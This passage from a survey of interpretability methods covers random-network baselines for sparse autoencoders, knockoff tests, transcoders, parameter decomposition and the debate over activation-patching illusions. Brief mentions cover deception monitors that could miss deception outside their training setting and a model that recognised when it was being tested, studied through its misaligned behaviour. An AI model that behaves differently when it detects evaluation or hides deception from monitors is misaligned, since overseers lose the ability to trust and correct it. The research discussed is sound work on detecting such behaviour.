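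Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and another randomised those too. A third version used the models' actual weights from before training. The researchers then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations of each version.

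As a control, a trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. A meaningful interpretability score should be near chance here.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens highlighted in various passages activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE. The trained networks had a clearer lead in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer transformer.

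A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it receives structured input. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few entries of $z$ are active at once. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions are new, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. The word "papers" still produces a consistent pattern, which an SAE can find. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they don't determine how much of their result comes from each effect.

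They did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, in the passages that activate it most, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and higher for one that responds to many. In trained networks, entropy increased from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way. One latent in an untrained network fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant people or shoes, and another fired on "papers" in passages about both sandpaper and student essays. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens *and* had descriptions that predicted them well.

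The random network's activations do contain the identity of the token, so a latent for "papers" describes them correctly. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the network learned the part. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and their entropy results suggest that they do.

Their result may also depend on the kind of data. They cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In language, a useful concept often corresponds to a word that appears only occasionally, so it is already sparse in the input. But a chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, has no token of its own.

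### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using an analysis that was common at the time, they found places in its brain where activity appeared to depend on the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 10,000 places with a 5% risk of a false positive at each would produce about 500 false positives by chance.

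The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its activation patterns still correlate with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but it wouldn't help when an effect is much larger than chance and just as large in a random network as in a trained one.

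For those cases, researchers can test directly against random networks. They first run their method on the trained network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then they make $B$ randomised versions of the network, run the whole method again on each, and record the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network beats all 20 random ones, for example, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

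*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to classifiers trained on activations. A classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but it was not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Classifiers for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those trained on the random networks only at the middle layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may well contain this information too. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

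A third experiment used a small Pythia model and the names of places. A linear predictor recovered about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end the difference from the random networks was about 25 standard deviations. This is very strong evidence that the trained layers contribute something, even though most of what the predictor uses was already in the embeddings.

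A null model with every weight randomised, including the embeddings, shows what the whole of training contributes. One that keeps the trained embeddings shows what the later layers contribute, and partly trained networks can show when a structure appeared. A poorly matched null model can exaggerate the difference from the trained network. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on untrained and randomised ones, and found a larger difference for the untrained models. They suspect that this is because weights change in size during training, and their randomised models preserve the trained sizes.

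### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method called knockoffs to account for testing many latents at once. An SAE may have 32,768 latents, so many will correlate with any label by chance. The method gives each latent a fake partner, a random variable with the same pattern of correlations with the other latents. It doesn't use the labels to make these fakes, so they can't contain any extra information about the labels.

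The next step is to train a classifier on the real latents and the fakes together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its fake partner, then

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

shows how much more useful the real one was. For a latent that adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j \leq -t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have $W_j \geq t$. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, one chooses the smallest $t$ for which

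$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq 0.1.$$

Enkhbayar tried this on the 512 most active latents from one layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 latents, and Enkhbayar concluded that only about 25% of the 512 carried information relevant to the task.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The method limits false discoveries, but it can miss latents that carry information, especially when several carry the same information. The 10% guarantee also depends on modelling the latents' distribution correctly. Enkhbayar treated them as normally distributed, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

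"Real" here means only that a latent helps to predict sentiment. A latent for Korean text would fail this test even if the network relied on it constantly, while one for the word "terrible" would probably pass in a random network. Knockoffs protect against chance correlations, but they don't show whether the network learned the structure or the text already contained it. To find out, researchers would still need to compare the results with those from random networks.

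### What a good score is worth

These experiments undermine the simplest version of the no-miracles argument. It is no miracle that an SAE's latents are easy to describe if latents from a random network are equally easy to describe. In Bayesian terms, $P(S \mid \neg R)$ is too large for the average interpretability score to be strong evidence for $R$.

The defence of the scores is that they were only ever a minimum requirement. Korznikov and colleagues accept that passing the standard tests may be necessary, and they describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against SAEs. The defence is most convincing for explained variance. A dictionary that explains only 10% of the variance isn't a complete account of a layer, though some of its latents might still be real. The defence is less convincing for interpretability, because something like Smith's hypothetical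 loop counter could be an important part of a network's computation and still score poorly.

A gap between a trained system and a well-matched null model is better evidence than the score itself. In the Gemma experiment, fully trained SAEs explained 85% of the variance, against 57% for an SAE with fixed random directions, so the learned directions fit the activations better. But on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs could explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features, so a better fit doesn't show that the directions are the right ones. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

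Harder tests could also make success more informative. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a description weak if it fits a few selected examples, and moderate if it predicts the latent's activity on new passages. For stronger evidence, the description should also predict correctly on passages chosen to make it fail, and distinguish the latent from similar ones. If someone described the "trainers" latent as responding to sports shoes, a passage that calls gym instructors "trainers" would expose the error. Descriptions of a random network's latents should be less likely to pass such tests by accident, unless they simply name the word that activates the latent.

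Comparisons with random parts still don't show that prediction requires dividing the activation into parts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers built on SAE latents do worse than logistic regression on the raw activations, even when data are scarce or labels are noisy. It treats such results, along with results from random baselines, as a reason to audit the benchmarks. If a method that doesn't divide the activation predicts a concept better, success at predicting that concept is poor evidence for any particular division.

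None of this refutes Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because they set stricter conditions. They require an explanation to predict what happens at every layer and to hold up under intervention, while an SAE can do well on most of these tests at a single layer. But their argument still depends on how often a wrong explanation would pass, so it needs the same kind of comparison. They suggest using statistical tests of proposed circuits for this, but concede in a footnote that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

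## Can a decomposition fit the activations and miss the computation?

A latent can beat every random baseline without being a unit the network computes with. Comparisons with random networks help show that training shaped a layer's activations, but later layers may not use the structure a latent describes, or may use it in different pieces. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this mismatch is likely whenever people decompose a single layer in isolation. In their view, such methods find features of the activations, which describe the layer's statistics, rather than features of the model, which are the units the network computes with.

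Apollo's researchers roughly defined features of the activations as those that give the shortest description of a layer's activations. They defined features of the model as those that give the simplest graph of the whole network, with features as nodes and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. The shortest description of one layer doesn't depend on what later layers do, so it may not give the simplest graph. The researchers described four kinds of case in which it wouldn't.

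### Structure in the data that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes something from two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, every pair $(x, y)$ lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. A method that looks for patterns in the activations will find the curve, because the curve makes the activations easier to describe, even though the network doesn't use it. Real data contain far more statistical relationships than a network of limited size can exploit, and many of them will still leave traces in its activations.

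The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...* gives the example of a hypothetical language model trained on text without Wikipedia pages. If an SAE is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes those pages, it may well produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format. Such a mistake could matter for safety. An SAE trained on a model's activations during games of Civilization and Risk might find a latent for strategic deception when the model relies on a more general feature related to power. A monitor that tracked the latent would then miss deception in other settings.

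These examples are hypothetical. Learning many of the relationships in text helps a network predict it, so a prominent pattern in the activations will often be one that the network uses. But the prominent patterns and the ones the network uses may not match completely, even if researchers train the SAE on the same text as the model.

### The right information in the wrong pieces

A network may also use the structure but divide it up differently. Imagine that a layer's activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 short segments. Later layers might instead read 100 directions, widely spaced along most of the curve and close together on a few stretches where small differences matter. Most of the 500 latents would match none of the 100 directions, and nothing in the activations shows which stretches are the important ones. (SAEs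 do find a curve like this in the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. It encodes each token's position in the text.)

The next case is the one with colours and shapes. Let the four coordinates of an activation stand for blue, red, square and circle, so that a blue square is

$$x = (1, 0, 1, 0),$$

and suppose that later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one latent for each coordinate rebuilds $x$ from two active latents, each at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each combination needs only "blue square". If that latent's direction has length 1, its strength is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. So the combined latents cost less whether the penalty counts active latents (1 against 2) or adds up their strengths (1.41 against 2).

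In the version with three colours and three shapes, the combined latents needed a larger dictionary. Here both dictionaries have four latents, so a limit on dictionary size can't rule out the combined latents. Weakening the sparsity penalty doesn't help either, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so any penalty above zero favours the combined latents.

The separate latents give a simpler graph of the whole network. Each of the four later calculations (is it blue, is it red, and so on) takes input from one latent, so there are four edges. With the combinations, each calculation needs two latents, as "blue" needs both "blue square" and "blue circle", so there are eight.

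For example, suppose a network draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers for things like size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". Someone who knew only about these latents would have no reason to expect that the right fifty numbers make the network draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

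### By-products of a calculation

Apollo's last case concerns directions that exist only because the network needed several neurons to compute one thing. Suppose a layer has to square a number $x$. A few ReLU units can do this only approximately. Take two hidden units,

$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big),$$

and let the next layer read them with weights 1 and 2:

| $x$ | $h$ | Output, $h_1 + 2h_2$ | Unread, $2h_1 - h_2$ |
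|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 |

The output is right for all three inputs. It depends only on how far $h$ extends along $(1, 2)$. The direction $(2, -1)$ is perpendicular to $(1, 2)$, so adding any multiple of it to $h$ doesn't change the output. Yet if the three inputs are equally common, this direction accounts for 35% of the variance in the activations. A dictionary containing only $(1, 2)$ would therefore explain only 65% of the variance, even though it would capture everything the next layer uses.

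An SAE with two latents could get a perfect score by pointing one along $(1, 0)$ and the other along $(2, 1)$. Only one would be active at a time, one when $x$ is 1 and the other when $x$ is 2. Neither would point in the direction that the network uses.

In this example, the output weights would reveal the problem. Apollo's researchers therefore also imagined a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, so each one's ten-dimensional space overlaps with many others. Perhaps only one direction in each space matters to later layers. Latents in these spaces could still look meaningful, because each would tend to be active on inputs that involve the same function, but their connections to the next layer would be very complicated.

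### Replies to the argument

Some readers thought SAEs could handle most of these cases. "Blue square" and "blue circle" together cover everything blue, so one can add up their effects on a later layer to get the effect of "blue". On this view, the SAE has found the right concepts at a different level of detail, and researchers can piece together the network's own variables by studying later layers. They can also measure each latent's effect on the output to identify patterns that the network doesn't use. In the squaring case, the latents would at least be active when the network has to square something.

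Apollo's side answered that much the same is true of neurons. Neurons describe the activations with no error, and in principle one could work out the network's features from them by studying later layers, but the decomposition was supposed to provide those features. The critics replied that a good SAE, unlike a list of neurons, would show us which human concepts are present, and that this would be a great achievement even if we didn't know how the network organised them. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools, but in making it the critics give up the claim that the latents are the network's own parts.

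Another reply, about the network that draws animals, was that a language model can do a huge number of different things but does only about one of them at a time, and no dictionary has room for every combination in every task. Two colours and two shapes need four latents whether the latents are separate or combined, but ten colours and ten shapes need either 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones. An SAE with a limited number of latents may therefore learn separate ones, even though the sparsity penalty always favours combined ones.

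The argument is only suggestive, because all four cases are thought experiments. They show how a decomposition could go wrong, but not how often real ones do. The post with the Wikipedia example proposes testing whether anyone can tell five SAE latents from five invented directions with similar properties, using the model's weights but not the dataset. This is possible in toy models of superposition, because the weights visibly line up with the features. Doing the same in a language model would be good evidence that the latents belong to the model.

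### Transcoders, crosscoders and end-to-end training

Apollo's researchers concluded that a decomposition has to use some information about what the network does with a layer. A transcoder, for example, takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In the squaring example, the transcoder would have to predict 0, 1 and 4, so the unread direction would be irrelevant. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. In end-to-end training, researchers judge an SAE or transcoder by its effect on the network's final output, which removes the reward for describing structure that doesn't affect that output.

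These methods still replace part of the network with a component of a different form, which may reach the same output by different steps. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced all four MLPs in a small language model with transcoders trained end to end. They trained some transcoders on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work on both.

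The transcoders did badly on activations unlike those they were trained on. The original model's loss was 2.71. Transcoders trained on the original activations added as little as 0.18 to this when they ran on those activations, but the same kind of transcoder added 2.9 to 3.5 when it had to work with errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained with such errors added as little as 0.32 when the errors were present and 1.6 to 2.2 on the original activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. Transcoders trained one at a time did better, but they still added 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together.

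### Taking the weights apart

The weights contain everything that a network has learned to compute. If researchers decompose them directly, a direction that no weight reads has no reason to turn up as a part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for this, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

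$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c.$$

The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. This requirement is weak by itself, because the whole network, treated as one component, satisfies it. The components should also be minimal, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input, and simple, meaning that their matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, while higher-rank matrices can use more.

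To enforce minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, and trains the top few to reproduce the output by themselves. These estimates aren't always accurate, and each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method that is less sensitive to its settings. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces,

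$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where a piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. A separate network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each piece for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, and the network's output should stay the same regardless. A penalty on the $g_c$ pushes as many of them as possible towards zero.

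This requirement can rule out the combined parts that sparsity favours. The blue square from earlier is $x = (1, 0, 1, 0)$. If the next weight matrix $W$ passes each coordinate unchanged to a different calculation, the obvious decomposition of $W$ has four pieces, one for each coordinate, and a blue square needs two of them. A rival decomposition has one piece for each combination, and its piece for blue squares is $\tfrac{1}{2}xx^\top$. That piece alone gives the right output for a blue square, so the rival decomposition seems more economical.

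For a blue square, the rival decomposition gives the wrong output if its other pieces are switched on as well. The piece for blue circles adds $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$, the piece for red squares adds $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and the output becomes $(1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5)$. In the obvious decomposition, the pieces for "red" and "circle" contribute nothing to a blue square, so switching them on doesn't change the output.

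Parameter decomposition has given encouraging results on toy models, where researchers know what to look for. In a model that represents five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it finds one component for each feature. In a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, it finds 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature.

A decomposition method can't always determine where one part ends and another begins. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a version of the five-feature model with an extra matrix in the middle that copies both dimensions. Its method finds two pieces in this matrix that are always active, but many different pairs add up to the same matrix, so the individual pieces have no meaning on their own.

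### Results on language models

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version of the method to the same four-layer language model. They had found that random values of $r_c$ were too lenient, because a decomposition could do well on average even if certain values made the output worse than random. So they added an adversary that searches for the most damaging values.

Without a requirement like this, one could invent a separate component for each training input, give it whatever weights produce the right output for that input, and mark it as unimportant for all others. This decomposition would reproduce the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. It fails once the components marked unimportant can also be on.

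The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices and ended up using about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. The model's loss depends on which pieces are on:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

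The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. The version with only the important pieces predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute. The text it generates looks broadly similar, but the pieces the method treats as unimportant clearly contribute something. The decomposition added about 0.32 to 0.42 to the loss both with and without earlier errors. The best transcoders added less than that in the setting they had trained for, and far more in the other.

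The adversary can still find combinations of "unimportant" pieces that wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think it would be desirable to require complete robustness, though. When circuits are in superposition, each inactive one adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary can remove only the inactive circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. Requiring complete robustness would therefore rule out a decomposition that most people would accept. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but suggest basing it on the changes people might realistically want to make to the model.

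Vigouroux and Sharkey take apart only the mechanisms a model uses on chosen inputs, and leave the rest in one large remainder. They first targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model, they took two pairs of pieces that seemed specific to these lines and swapped the directions they write in. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training hadn't rewarded the pieces for being swappable, so this is better evidence than a good reconstruction score. But it is a very easy case, since the model had memorised two short sequences.

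The same experiment shows that a decomposition of weights can also fit the data and miss the computation. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a decomposition on the two lines alone, it reproduced the right completions, but removing any of its pieces badly damaged the model's predictions on other text. Two short inputs produce activations in only a few directions, and the pieces can do anything in the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey avoided this by including general text in training.

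*Weights Read and Write Features* argues instead that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations should narrow them down. Its method learns one set of sparse latents that both rebuild the residual stream and determine which pieces of a weight matrix are active. The paper compared methods by giving a language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth that belonged to another piece, then asking it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With the new method's pieces, the language model was right 62% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 57% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% and 22% for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

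This is a warning about how well that method scales, but not a strong one. The comparison covers a single matrix in each model, and a rival team ran it. That team gave the sparsity penalty the same weight in every model, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as one of the settings that most often need tuning. (An adaptive version of the penalty didn't change the team's conclusions.)

The new method also drops two requirements because they didn't improve its results. The pieces no longer have to add up to the original weights, and the unimportant ones no longer have to be removable in any combination. Without these requirements, an ordinary transcoder also counts as a parameter decomposition, and the blue square problem returns. A latent for "blue square" shortens the description of the residual stream, and a piece that it switches on can give the right output for blue squares, but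 training doesn't test what happens if the other pieces are on.

### What counts as simple

Parameter decomposition handles some of Apollo's cases. It doesn't need to include directions that the weights don't use, and combined parts can fail when other parts are switched on. But many sets of parts can add up to the same weights, and the choice between them depends partly on what the researcher counts as simple.

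Rank turns out to be an imperfect measure of simplicity. Suppose two unrelated circuits read different directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, but write to the same direction $u$. Their sum is

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top,$$

which also has rank one, so the method can treat them as a single piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice, where some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

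They responded by adding a penalty on pieces that matter often. If a piece is fully important at $n$ of the $N$ tokens in a batch, it costs

$$\frac{n}{N}\log_2(1+n).$$

In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one piece that matters at 500 of them adds about 4.48 to the penalty, while two pieces that each matter at 250 add about 3.99 together. Splitting the merged circuits therefore lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify this formula in terms of description length, but they settled on it largely by trial and error. They say that they have no reason to think it is the best one, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

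The method also works less well for circuits that are always active. When Bushnaq and colleagues announced their results, a reader worried that the most important circuits to interpret, such as any that drive deception, might be active on many tokens. The reply was that the method can find parts that are active on many tokens. For example, it uses just two parts, both active almost everywhere, to capture one attention layer's tendency to attend to the previous token. But it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that were all active on every token, and it couldn't separate circuits that are always active together.

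A more basic assumption is that a network's mechanisms combine by simple addition in its weights. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned this, and that nobody has tested separating real circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

Minimality can also remove mechanisms that the network really has. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number, and randomly disabled one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to do the job alone. Either layer was then enough to give the right output, and the decomposition left out much of the redundant machinery. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed how a language model handles CSS, the code that styles web pages. Someone who used such a decomposition to delete a fact from a model could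 remove every part it identified and find that the model could still produce the fact.

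## Do interventions prove that a part is real?

A part can describe a network's activations well even though later layers never use it. The obvious check is to change the part and see whether the network behaves differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking turned this intuition into an argument for believing in things nobody can see. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists who were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They suspended a small ball of niobium and adjusted its charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking commented, "if you can spray them then they are real". According to this view, entity realism, we should believe in the things we can use to produce effects, even if our theories about them are wrong.

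Hacking didn't think that every effect showed something was real. In his view, people can experiment on something without being committed to its existence, but it is hard for them to doubt something they rely on as a tool for studying something else. Some interpretability work comes close to this. When researchers subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to stop it from recognising tests, they were using the direction as a tool to study the model's misaligned behaviour.

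### Ways to intervene

In an ablation, researchers remove a part by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and check what the network can no longer do. If the network can no longer add but still does everything else, it probably needed that part for addition.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

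Researchers can also patch a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations on two inputs, patching from A into B gives

$$x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

The result extends as far along $v$ as $x_A$ does, and matches $x_B$ in every other respect.

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to an activation, or by holding a latent at a chosen value, while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, and the model answered "Walk". When they held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its highest normal value, the model answered "Walk across the bridge".

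An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a particular algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, copy that part from one run into another, and make the same substitution in the algorithm. The earlier test of whether a network adds 1 + 2 + 5 by first adding 1 and 2 was of this kind. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

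$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{tests in which the two outputs match}}{\text{all tests}}.$$

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% means the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions the researchers performed. The network might behave differently under other interventions, and another algorithm might score just as well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement doesn't establish where each of the algorithm's variables is located in the network.

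Researchers seldom know in advance which part to copy. Distributed alignment search finds a candidate by training a direction, or a set of directions, until patches along it produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Interventions can show that a latent accompanies a computation without affecting it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its arguments, so a model has to keep track of how many arguments are still missing. The researchers found an SAE latent that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. They held it at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. In the examples they report, the model still produced the correct number of missing expressions, whether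 four or eight. Changing a latent that was active only on adjectives also had no visible effect on the output.

### The subspace illusion

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction.

A simple example is a layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 has value 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read neuron 2, but it is 0 on every real input. The layer's activation is $(1, 0)$ with the concept and $(-1, 0)$ without it. Patching neuron 1 alone does nothing because no later layer reads it, and patching neuron 2 alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

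Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations extend $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so patching from the input with the concept into the one without it gives

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,1).$$

Neuron 2 now has the value 1, which it never has on real inputs, and the network's output changes. The patch has turned a difference in neuron 1 into a change in neuron 2, which the network never does by itself.

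Makelov and colleagues also built a network that does use the information, but somewhere else. It has three neurons, takes a number $x$, and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Suppose the input is 1, and researchers patch in the activation's component along the diagonal of neurons 1 and 2 from a run on 5. The activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as we would expect if the diagonal stored $x$. This works for any pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet neuron 3, which normally carries $x$ to the output, still has its old value of 1.

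They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences about two people that break off just before the last name. For example, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the model should add "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but the earlier research had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on this MLP anyway, and also on the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds:

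| What they patched | Preference reduced by | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

At 100%, the model would on average have no preference between the names. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model to give the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. This would be very strange if the MLP passed on the signal through that direction. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that has no effect on the MLP's output. The MLP's activations have 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect the output.

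### Was it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, whose group had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They saw these cases as discoveries about representations spread over several neurons, and argued that Makelov's test would also rule out directions that everyone accepts.

Their example was neuron 3 in the three-neuron network. The output depends only on the activation's component along $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of neuron 3's direction along that vector is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they used only this part for the patch from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. This was an 80% loss of neuron 3's effect, so by this test neuron 3 would be an illusion too.

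But this calculation doesn't apply the test correctly. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ to the activation and the output is 5, so neuron 3 passes. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it eliminates the loss.) The diagonal now passes as well. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the part of any other direction that doesn't affect the output leaves that same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in the example that was supposed to illustrate the difference. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can give the diagonal the role of neuron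 3. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also thought that the GPT-2 experiment had failed to find anything. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the patch flipped only 4.2% of its predictions. They pointed out that a fall in log-odds can look impressive even when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that small contributions still matter, because several components often add to the same signal and three patches this strong would reliably flip the prediction.

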